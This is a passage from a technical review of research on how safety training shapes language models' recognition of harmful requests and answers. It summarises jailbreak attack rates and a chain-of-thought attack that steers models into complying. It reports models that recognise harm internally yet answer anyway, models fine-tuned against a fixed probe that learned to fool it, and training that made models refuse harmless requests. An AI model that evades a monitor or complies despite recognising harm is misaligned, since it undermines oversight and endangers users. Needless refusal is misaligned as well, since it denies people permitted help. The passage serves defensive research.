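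Ding, Kuang and colleagues also deleted words from the jailbreaks to find which most affected the output. The 15 most influential words overlapped about twice as much with the original harmful request when Qwen and Gemma had to judge a request as when they had to answer it (0.33 compared with 0.16). The harmful content seems to affect the models' output more when they are asked to judge it.

### The model's own judgement as a reward

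Ding, Sun and colleagues used this ability in a training method called Self-Discrimination-Guided Optimization (SDGO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model scores its own answers. The model may or may not recognise a request as harmful, and its answer may be safe or unsafe, which gives four possible cases. The table shows how often each occurred for Qwen2.5-7B on 480 jailbreaks before training. Ding, Sun and colleagues published the figures for the two cases in which recognition and answer do not match, and the other two figures follow from the attack success rate of 81 percent.

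| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request recognised as harmful | 13% | 62% |
| Request not recognised as harmful | 6% | 19% |

SDGO is meant to move the 62 percent into the cell to its left. For each request, the model writes eight answers, then judges the request and each answer. The reward depends on both verdicts:

| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
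| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

The model also judges whether each answer is appropriate. If an answer is safe but inappropriate, the reward changes sign, so refusing a harmless request earns −0.5. GRPO then updates the model using these rewards. Ding, Sun and colleagues ran three rounds with 2,000 examples each, collecting new answers from the latest model in each round. The data included ordinary requests, some in the same jailbreak templates as the harmful ones, so the template alone did not determine whether the model should refuse.

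The reward depends on the accuracy of the model's judgements. If the model mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one and also approves its own harmful answer, that answer earns 0.5 and a refusal earns −0.5, so training pushes the model towards complying. Before training, Qwen failed to recognise about a quarter of the harmful test requests as harmful.

The method nonetheless worked very well on these attacks, cutting the attack success rate from 34 to 0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 81 to 0 percent for Qwen. On a second test, with requests from another collection and two kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data, the rate fell from 28 to 0 percent for Llama and from 51 to 3 percent for Qwen. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by at most three points. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 6 to 10 percent for Llama and from 2 to 6 percent for Qwen.

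### Recognition before and after refusal training

Ding, Sun and colleagues compared SDGO with ordinary refusal training, in which the models imitated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the training requests. They do not report how often the models recognised harmful requests before and after, but their main results allow a calculation. All figures are percentages of the test requests:

$$\text{recognised} = 100 - \text{ASR} - u + r$$

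Here $u$ is the share of requests that the model did not recognise but answered safely, and $r$ is the share that it recognised but answered unsafely. Subtracting $r$ from the ASR gives the share that it did not recognise and answered unsafely. Adding $u$ gives the total share of unrecognised requests, and subtracting this total from 100 gives the share that the model recognised. For Llama before training, that share is $100-34-15+21=72$.

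| | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR | Llama 3.1 8B, recognised | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR | Qwen2.5-7B, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34% | 72% | 81% | 75% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 11% | 64% | 41% | 70% |
| Refusal training | 4% | 98% | 6% | 100% |
| SDGO | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the ASR and the four-way counts are based on the same requests and the same verdicts on the answers. The figures are approximate, because Qwen's published overall ASR of 81 percent is slightly lower than the 82.5 percent average of its rates for the four attacks. An error of that size is too small to explain a rise of about 25 points.

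In the second test, recognition also rose after refusal training, from 73–81 percent to 91–93 percent for Llama and from 57–65 percent to about 96 percent for Qwen. The ranges allow for two ways of combining results from the test's four attacks, which have unequal numbers of requests. The published attack success rate appears to be a simple average of the four rates, while the four-way counts may pool all 300 requests.

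Neither method trained the models to give verdicts, although SDGO uses their verdicts as rewards. Learning to answer safely must therefore have improved their recognition too. The safety reminder, by contrast, made answers safer without improving recognition.

Every request in the test was harmful, so the rise could still mean that the models became more likely to call any request harmful. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that instructions alone can change how likely a model is to refuse. Refusal training also increased refusals of harmless XSTest requests, from 6 to 12 percent for Llama and from 2 to 17 percent for Qwen.

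Those refusals give a rough idea of how much of the result could be explained by a change in the models' readiness to label requests harmful. Under the signal detection model, a criterion shift that raised Llama's recognition from 72 to 98 percent would also raise a false positive rate of 6 percent to about 47 percent. For Qwen, a shift that raised recognition from 75 to 99 percent would raise a false positive rate of 2 percent to about 34 percent. The observed increases in refusals were much smaller, so sensitivity may have improved as well. But refusing a request is not the same as labelling it harmful, and XSTest requests are not jailbreaks. A direct test would have the models judge harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates.

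Ding, Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen directly on judging requests, using 2,520 harmful requests with verdicts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the same calculation, recognition on the second test rose by only about ten points, to 66–76 percent, compared with more than 30 points after refusal training. This comparison was not controlled, because the two data sets contained different requests and the verdict data covered only harmful ones. The ASR fell from 51 to 46 percent after training on the verdicts. When the researchers added the same verdict data after SDGO, the ASR fell from 3 percent to zero.

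### Why refusals teach more about requests than answers

The training objective offers a plausible reason for this difference. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe safety fine-tuning as a weighted combination of two losses, one for refusing harmful requests and one for helping with harmless ones. If $\rho(x)$ is the probability that the model refuses request $x$, the loss on each answer splits into the choice between refusing and helping, and the wording of the answer given that choice. The loss for the choice is

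$$-\alpha\sum_{x\in D_h}\log\rho(x)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{x\in D_b}\log\big(1-\rho(x)\big)$$

where $D_h$ is the set of harmful requests, $D_b$ the set of harmless ones, and $\alpha$ the weight on safety. This is the standard loss for training a classifier with two classes. Apart from the weights, it would be the same if the model had to output "harmful" or "harmless" instead of a refusal or some help. A data set of refusals and helpful answers therefore labels each request implicitly, even when it contains no written labels, as in plain AfriGuard training.

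The same data do not label answers in this way, because they contain no unsafe answers for the model to reject.

The formula also suggests that a model can learn to refuse too much if the harmless requests are missing or poorly chosen. If $\alpha=1$, the second sum disappears and the model can minimise the loss by refusing everything. If the harmless requests are about unrelated subjects, the model can minimise the loss by refusing anything that resembles the harmful set, even harmless requests.

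Xue and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4o to remove the harmful parts from the training requests. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about getting the documents legally and securely. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B that its developer had modified to refuse less, and detected refusals by searching for stock phrases.

| Harmless requests | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained with ordinary instructions added |
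|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful parts removed | 3.6% refused | 100% refused | 71.4% refused |
| Rewritten to be much less similar | 2.0% refused | 96.4% refused | 45.4% refused |

The refusal rate fell as the requests became less similar to the training data, so the model had partly learned to refuse in response to harmless content that appeared alongside the harmful content. Xue and colleagues call these cues refusal triggers. In a related experiment on Llama 2, the ordinary requests that the model refused were closer to such triggers in its internal representations than the ordinary requests it answered.

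Training on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones reduced unnecessary refusals. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 such requests and their answers. The modified Llama 3 then refused 56 percent of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, a collection of matched harmful and harmless requests, compared with 96 percent after training with ordinary instructions. On school mathematics problems, refusals fell from 95.8 to 1.0 percent. However, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent, still far below the 85.7 percent before any safety training.

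Each scenario in AfriGuard's data comes with both safe and unsafe requests. A model therefore can't decide whether to refuse from mentions of Goma, refugees or aid organisations, and has to use something closer to the intent. This may help explain why Tiny Aya Earth improved on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests. The results of Xue and colleagues suggest that training on refusals alongside harmless requests on unrelated subjects would instead teach a model to flag anything on a subject similar to the refused requests. Their experiments measured refusals, though, so they don't show whether the model would also have judged those harmless requests to be harmful if asked.

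The range of harms covered by safety data also matters. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited many language models and found that their safety behaviour gives some demographic groups, such as disabled people, less protection than others from language that targets them. It suggests that this is because safety data concentrate on the most publicly prominent kinds of harm, but it could not check this from the models' behaviour.

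Safety training may also improve verdicts without improving a model's ability to recognise harmful requests. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models before and after post-training. Before post-training, simple classifiers could already tell harmful from harmless requests using the models' internal activity, and they did not do systematically better afterwards. But in all 18 models, certain components favoured refusal words more strongly after post-training when the request was harmful. Better verdicts might likewise come from a model making better use of information it already had.

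Better recognition of harmful requests does not fully explain the results for answers. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on STAR-1 became better at recognising harmful requests, but they flagged fewer of the unsafe answers to jailbreaks. If they had simply judged each answer by its request, they would have flagged more of the answers to jailbreaks as unsafe.

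## What models represent about harm and what they say about it

A model that labels a harmful answer safe may lack the information needed to recognise the harm, or it may have that information but not use it in its verdict. Scores on verdicts cannot distinguish these explanations. For example, Zhang and colleagues' models flagged fewer unsafe answers after STAR-1 training, but their internal activity might still have represented the harm in those answers.

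Researchers can look for unused ability by asking a model for a safety check before it acts. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gave models ordinary tasks to perform on harmful material supplied by the user. Asking for a check first significantly reduced harmful responses in every model. Telling the models not to check made little difference for most of them, so they were probably not checking by default. When they did check, they followed their own verdicts more than 93.5 percent of the time. However, asking for a check also suggests that the material may be dangerous, which could make a model more likely to judge it harmful. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activity.

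### Directions and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called a hidden state or activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To look for a concept such as harmfulness, researchers feed the model harmful and harmless requests, average the hidden states of each group, and take the difference:

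$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ are the two averages, and dividing their difference by its length gives the direction $v$ a length of one. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference of means the standard method. The dot product $v\cdot h$ measures how far a hidden state $h$ lies along $v$, so it can serve as a harmfulness score.

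Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the harmful requests average $(4,1)$ and the harmless ones $(1,5)$. The difference is $(3,-4)$, which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives $v=(0.6,-0.8)$. Along $v$, the averages score 1.6 and −3.4. A new request at $(3,2)$ scores 0.2, which is closer to the harmful average.

A direction that separates two groups may play no part in what the model does. Steering tests this by adding the direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

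$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. In the example, adding $5v$ to the harmless average gives the harmful average. If the model then treats a harmless request as harmful, the direction has a causal effect on its behaviour.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Chat templates add a few fixed tokens between the user's last word and the model's answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the end of the whole prompt. At each position, they located one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the requests the model got wrong, meaning harmful ones it accepted and harmless ones it refused.

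At the last token of the request, the model's hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In many of its mistakes, then, the model had classified the request correctly at the earlier position but still gave the wrong kind of response.

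*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also considers another possible explanation for the second pattern, that the end of the prompt still encodes harmfulness but the model misclassifies the requests it handles wrongly. Ordinary steering cannot rule this out, because adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion" test, in which the correct response to a harmful request sounds like agreement. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

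| Request | Without steering | Steered along harmfulness | Steered towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

In this test, "Certainly" meant that a request was harmful and "No" meant that it was harmless. Adding the refusal direction to the cake request left the answer at "No", although it should have produced "Certainly" if that direction carried the model's judgement of harm. Adding the harmfulness direction did change the answer. For the bomb request, adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote words that sound like refusal, even when they mean that the request is harmless.

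If safety training strengthens the push towards refusal, its effect on verification scores might depend on which of the permitted verdicts sounds more like a refusal. However, the inversion test does not show what happens when a model declines to answer at all, because "No" is an answer to the question.

The two directions were nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. That figure alone is weak evidence that they work separately. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, 2025) showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other when researchers intervene on them, and found several independent refusal directions in the same model. The main evidence for separate harmfulness and refusal signals is therefore the inversion test.

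Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness clusters into a classifier, Latent Guard, which labels a request by which cluster the model's hidden state is closer to. It correctly classified 75 percent of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3. So in about three quarters of these cases, Qwen2's hidden state contained the information needed to recognise the harm, but Qwen2 still answered.

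These requests were all harmful, so the 75 percent measures recall and could be high partly because Latent Guard flags requests readily. But Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, which makes that explanation less likely. Across jailbreak methods, it performed comparably to or better than Llama Guard 3, and the persuasion result was one of its largest advantages.

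Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. This reversed their behaviour but had little effect on where harmful requests fell along the harmfulness direction. A model can therefore stop refusing harmful requests and still distinguish them internally from harmless ones.

### Recognition while the model is answering

Latent Guard classifies requests, but verification means judging answers. Chua and colleagues averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the answer. They built a second harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with ordinary answers to safe requests, and a second refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers.

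Chua and colleagues then examined three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. While the model was reading the request, one kind suppressed the refusal signal, one suppressed the harmfulness signal, and one suppressed both. Once the model began to answer, the harmfulness signal reappeared. For two of the three kinds it was about as strong as in ordinary harmful answers. For the third it was weaker, but still distinct from the signal in harmless answers. They conclude that a model can recognise harmful content as it writes it, even when it failed to recognise that the request was harmful.

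The harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful answers to harmful requests with ordinary answers to safe requests, so it could partly reflect the subject of the conversation rather than whether the answer is harmful. The refusal direction is closer to the contrast that verification requires, because it comes from comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same harmful request. But the safe answers are all refusals, so it cannot show whether the model distinguishes a harmful answer from a safe, helpful one.

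If models recognise harm without acting on it, linking recognition to refusal should make them safer. HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues propose, attempts this. For a harmful request, part of its loss is

$$L_h=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the hidden states align with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and $m$ is a target level. The loss falls to zero only when both signals reach the target. A similar term applies during the answer, and harmless requests get a penalty for activating either direction.

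HARC cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 for Qwen2.5-7B, without increasing unnecessary refusals. This fits the idea that the models already recognised harm but did not use that recognition. But the training also strengthened the harmfulness signal and included ordinary refusal examples, so the drop does not measure the effect of the link alone.

### Why separability is weak evidence

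A probe, which is a classifier that reads a model's hidden states, can separate harmful from harmless requests even when the model has learned nothing about harm. Maruyama and Pace showed this in a 2026 technical report using 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions saved throughout training. The checkpoints range from the random initial weights to the finished chat model.

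For each checkpoint, they computed a harm direction for each of seven categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime, and one for harm in general. They computed each category direction from 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection. They used AUROC to measure how well the directions separated new harmful requests from new harmless ones, drawn from the same sources.

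The scores were nearly perfect from the start, when the model's weights were still random. An untrained network cannot represent harm, but it turns different words into different activations. Harmful requests contain words that rarely appear in ordinary instructions, so a direction can separate the two groups by those words alone.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test requests with different vocabulary and the same meaning. The early scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy, so cues other than vocabulary must have survived the rewriting.

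The most convincing test paired harmful requests with harmless versions that kept the sentence structure and replaced only the harmful content. The untrained model scored near chance on these pairs, and scores rose over training roughly as one would expect if the model were learning about harm. When the harmless versions also had a different sentence structure, scores were again high early in training. Olmo 3 did eventually learn a distinction that goes beyond individual words, but detecting it required carefully matched data.

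*False Sense of Security* (2025), which supplied these matched requests, found the same weakness in trained models. Probes for harmful requests were more than 98 percent accurate on data similar to their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. In some cases it was close to zero, far worse than guessing. That can happen when all the test requests belong to one class and the probe labels them all as the other, so some of the loss may come from a misplaced threshold.

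These results also bear on the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found. Shared vocabulary could make harmful requests cluster together, whether or not the model accepts them. It is a less natural explanation for the harmless requests that the models refused, which were closer to the harmless cluster at the last token of the request even though they probably contained alarming words. The steering results are further evidence against the vocabulary explanation. It is not obvious why a direction that only tracked vocabulary would change the model's answer about whether a request about a cake is harmful.

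### How training changes the directions

The Olmo checkpoints also show when the harm directions changed. Maruyama and Pace compared the directions from every pair of checkpoints and found three groups: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and everything after pretraining. Directions were similar within a group and much less similar between groups. Among the late stages, supervised fine-tuning shifted the directions most, and most of that shift persisted through preference training to the final model.

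The shift occurred in every category of harm, so it may not be specific to harm. Learning to follow instructions could have rotated many internal directions at once, but Maruyama and Pace leave open whether it did. They also did not know how many training steps separated the two checkpoints, so the size of the shift may partly reflect the amount of training.

The directions for privacy violations and hate speech, which had been furthest from the direction for general harm, moved somewhat closer to it during supervised fine-tuning. The privacy direction remained an outlier, and the categories never merged into a single direction.

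Maruyama and Pace next used directions from six checkpoints to steer the final chat model. Without steering, the model refused about 31 percent of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made its output incoherent. Those from later in pretraining had modest but predictable effects, and those from after pretraining raised refusals sharply even at low strength. Steering towards harmlessness lowered refusals only slightly, so weakening the harmfulness signal was not enough to stop the model from refusing.

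They take the strong effect of the later directions as a sign that post-training makes a model more sensitive to harm. The experiment cannot establish this, because they steered the same model every time and changed only the directions. A direction may work better on the model it came from, or on a closely related one. Testing sensitivity would require steering the model before and after post-training, each time with the direction taken from that version.

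Models seem to represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests long before post-training. Directions from the final model also separated the two kinds of request in checkpoints from about step 80,000 of pretraining onwards. That comparison used the easy test data, so differences in vocabulary may explain part of the result. But the result agrees with Weng and colleagues, who found that classifiers could separate such requests before post-training and did no better afterwards.

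The kind of training may also affect internal representations. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) adapted models to particular tasks by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Supervised fine-tuning shifted several alignment-related directions in the models' representations and reduced the separation between the groups those directions distinguish, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the directions. Changes in the directions correlated strongly with changes in behaviour.

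That pattern resembles the verification results of Zhang and colleagues, in which supervised training on STAR-1 lowered every model's score and reinforcement learning had smaller, mixed effects. It could explain a real loss of sensitivity. But the study that found the pattern trained models on ordinary tasks, and nobody seems to have examined the STAR-1 models' activations while they judged answers.

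An experiment of that kind would have to fit a new direction after training, because a direction fitted before training could miss information that the model still has. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* trained models that had no working refusal mechanism, using a probe for harmful content as the training signal. When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to produce activations that the probe classified as harmless while still writing mostly harmful text, and the harmful content remained detectable in the activations.

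### Safety training as a gate on the output

If models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests before safety training, the training may mainly add a gate, a mechanism that blocks some answers without changing the model's ability to produce them. Two studies from 2024 made the early case for this view.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. They tested models on 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1 percent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, but when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. For pretrained Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4 percent to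 between 1.0 and 14.1 percent. The pretrained models already usually continued a refusal safely, so safety training could make them look safe just by changing the first few words of their answers.

To check whether real safety training does this, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers $y$ and measured how much the chat and pretrained models' predictions differed at each position $k$:

$$D_k=\sum_{w}\pi_{\text{chat}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

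The sum is over every possible next token $w$, given the request $x$ and the answer so far. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models predicted its continuation much as the pretrained models did, and the share of answers they completed harmfully rose from near zero to more than half.

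The training data help to explain this. People who write example answers for training do not normally begin an answer with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it gets no penalty for what it would write there. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument, proving that under certain conditions the updates from both supervised fine-tuning and preference training stay concentrated on the early tokens throughout training.

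There is therefore little reason to expect shallow training to improve how well a model judges complete harmful answers, although predicting how a harmful text continues is a different task from judging it.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied the weights of small models trained on an artificial language. Each request in the language combines an operation with the material it applies to, because harm depends on both. For example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are harmless, but designing a bomb is not. The models learned to carry out safe requests and to answer unsafe ones with a single "null" token. The researchers then examined the difference between the weights before and after safety training, $\Delta W=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}$.

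The change to the weights was small and acted almost entirely on unsafe requests. Jain and colleagues tested its role by scaling it, using the weights $W_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\Delta W$. Scaling it beyond its trained size ($\alpha>1$) made models trained with the weakest method more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving performance on safe requests. Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe requests, so the change had little effect on them. Comparisons of pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave similar results where the researchers could repeat the analysis.

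Safety training also moved the activations of safe and unsafe requests further apart. This separation could reflect how the models respond rather than better recognition of harm, because they had learned to give all unsafe requests the same response. Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the two token positions is relevant because one would expect the decision to refuse to dominate activations near the start of the answer.

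### Evidence from removing weights

More recent evidence suggests that safety training also changes how a model produces harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that harmful answers depend on and other abilities do not. They scored each weight $W_{ij}$ by

$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}\big[\,W_{ij}\cdot\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}\,\big]$$

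where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is low when the model finds that answer likely, and $\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}$ is how fast the loss rises with the weight. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$, so a negative score marks a weight that supports harmful answers. The researchers selected the weights with the strongest support, excluded any that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

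This removed only 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers under eight kinds of jailbreak, with limited damage to their general abilities. Removing weights selected using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of other types, such as hate speech. When refusal was blocked as well, the models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers, so the effect was not just an increase in refusals.

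Harmful answers were much harder to remove without damaging other abilities in pretrained models than in chat models. This comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training, since chat models also receive other training. But instruction training alone does not seem to be enough to separate harmful answers from other abilities. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation once its ability to refuse was suppressed.

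Orgad and colleagues also tracked the separation through the training of Olmo 3 7B. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, it depended largely on refusal and collapsed when they suppressed refusal. From the preference-training stage onwards, they could impair harmful answers beyond the effect of refusal. This change may have appeared then because preference training, unlike imitation of safe answers, also uses rejected answers, though the additional training could also have contributed.

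In Olmo 3, the largest late shift in the harm directions and the deeper change in the weights came at different stages. The shift is in how the model represents requests and the weight change is in how it produces harmful answers, so neither means that the model judges answers better.

Orgad and colleagues tested judgement more directly by removing the weights for harmful answers. The models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. The weights for producing harmful answers, refusing requests, explaining harm and detecting it overlapped very little, and removing the weights for either harmful answers or refusal left the other intact. If producing and detecting harm depend on different weights, training can change one with little effect on the other, as happened in several of the behavioural experiments. However, the detection test used pairs of harmful and harmless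 items and did not ask models to verify complete answers to a given request.

Refusals complicated this test, as they do other tests of verdicts. The altered models often refused to explain or detect harm, and their ability to do so became visible only when the researchers wrote the start of the models' answers. Orgad and colleagues therefore describe refusal as a gate, although their other results show that training changes more than refusal.

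### Judgement after refusal is removed

If judging harm is separate from refusing harmful requests, a model that has stopped refusing should sometimes still be able to judge harm. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had been made to stop refusing in different ways and answered harmful requests at similar rates. The versions changed by reinforcement learning still judged harmful requests about as well as the originals, while those changed by supervised training had largely lost this ability.

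The preserved judgements are further evidence that a model can recognise harm and answer anyway. The collapse is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the internal harmfulness signal, so a model might stop judging requests to be harmful while keeping the information behind those judgements. But supervised training also changed internal representations the most in Kabir and Tiganj's comparison, and some of that information may have been lost too. Their test used only harmful requests, so the models might also have become less ready to call anything harmful.

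A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to what it represents, because models that refuse equally often can differ internally. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compared two versions of a model that differed only in their earlier exposure to harmful data. Both had gone through the same final safety training and refused almost every harmful request in a benchmark. However, hazardous concepts were more accessible in one version's activations than in the other's, and the two versions responded differently to the same harmful training later on.

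## Training models to verify and the effect on their answers

Conventional safety training trains a model to give safe answers, but not to judge whether answers are safe. Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse with a method they call SInternal (short for Safety Internal), which trains a model only to judge answers. The models they trained this way gave much safer answers themselves.

### Learning from critiques of the model's own answers

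SInternal starts from 2,000 harmful and 1,915 harmless requests, which Zhang and colleagues took from WildJailbreak and STAR-1. It then has four steps:

1. The model, before any safety training, answers each request eight times.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 reads each answer along with the request and the safety specification. It writes a short critique that ends in a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe".
3. For each harmful request, the researchers keep one safe and one unsafe answer with their critiques. If all eight answers got the same verdict, they discard the request. For each harmless request, they keep a single answer and its critique.
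4. They fine-tune the model to reproduce the critiques and verdicts.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)\sim D_{\text{ver}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid S,x,y)\big]$$

where $c$ is the critique with its verdict, and $S$, $x$ and $y$ are the specification, the request and the answer. In ordinary safety fine-tuning the answer $y$ is what the model learns to write. Here the model only reads it, so nothing in the loss rewards it for writing a safe answer.

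The final set has about 6,000 examples. The maximum possible was 5,915 (two for each harmful request and one for each harmless one), so the untrained models must have given both safe and unsafe answers to nearly every harmful request.

Training on pairs of answers to the same harmful request, one safe and one unsafe, prevents the model from relying on the request alone. If it did, it would give both answers the same label and get one wrong. Refusal data contain no such pairs.

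### How well the models then judge answers

On the same verification test as before, F1 rose from between 48 and 72 for the original models to 85.9 for the 7B model, 89.0 for the 8B model and 89.3 for the 14B model. These scores imply that the trained models caught at least 75, 80 and 81 percent of the unsafe answers, respectively. The original 7B model caught at most about 40 percent.

The test favours SInternal, however. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training verdicts and labelled the test answers, using the same prompt both times. A high score therefore shows agreement with Claude, including on borderline cases where another labeller might disagree and on cases Claude gets wrong. The test requests also come from WildJailbreak, and the answers come from the same original models that supplied the training answers. The models trained on STAR-1 or with GRPO had no comparable chance to learn how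 Claude labels answers.

Some of the gain could therefore come from a change of standard, because a model that already recognised harm but had a looser standard than Claude's would also improve by adopting Claude's. Testing with human labels and answers from unfamiliar models would better show how much the models had learned about harm in general.

### Effects on the models' answers

Zhang and colleagues used Llama-Guard, not Claude, to grade the models' own answers. The table gives results for the 7B, 8B and 14B models in that order. The chain-of-thought attack, H-CoT, inserts reasoning that leads the model towards complying.

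| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, chain-of-thought attack | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 / 48.4 / 44.4% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 90.8 / 96.0 / 95.6% |
| STAR-1 | 30.0 / 18.4 / 18.4% | 98 / 100 / 100% | 77.2 / 86.8 / 94.0% |
| SInternal | 21.6 / 13.6 / 6.8% | 92 / 94 / 90% | 89.6 / 92.0 / 98.0% |
| GRPO | 12.4 / 6.0 / 4.4% | 96 / 94 / 96% | 93.6 / 98.8 / 99.2% |
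| STAR-1, then GRPO | 8.8 / 0.8 / 3.6% | 98 / 78 / 98% | 89.6 / 93.6 / 96.0% |
| SInternal, then GRPO | 3.2 / 1.2 / 0.4% | 64 / 38 / 62% | 94.3 / 98.4 / 99.2% |

SInternal, which trains models on critiques alone, cut the attack success rate against the 14B model on WildJailbreak from 44.4 to 6.8 percent, compared with 18.4 percent after STAR-1. With 250 test requests, the difference between the two methods is about 4 standard errors. The difference is only about 2 standard errors for the 7B model and 1.5 for the 8B model, but SInternal also did better than STAR-1 on two other sets of jailbreaks for all three models, and it led to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

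STAR-1 did as well as or better than SInternal on plainly worded harmful requests. The 7B model's attack success rate on these was 2.9 percent after STAR-1 and 7.0 percent after SInternal. This is unsurprising, since SInternal does not train models to refuse.

SInternal used two passes through about 6,000 examples written by Claude, while STAR-1 used four passes through about 1,900 written by DeepSeek-R1. The amount of data is probably not the main reason for the difference in results, because Zhang and colleagues found that SInternal with half its data still beat supervised training on expert answers, but the choice of model that wrote the examples could still matter.

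Rewarding safe answers directly worked better than SInternal on WildJailbreak, as the GRPO row shows. SInternal was more useful as a starting point for GRPO. Training with SInternal and then GRPO gave the lowest ASR for the 7B and 14B models, and was the only training that substantially weakened the chain-of-thought attack on all three models. Every score on that attack is an even number, which suggests a test of only 50 requests, but sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps of 30 points or more.

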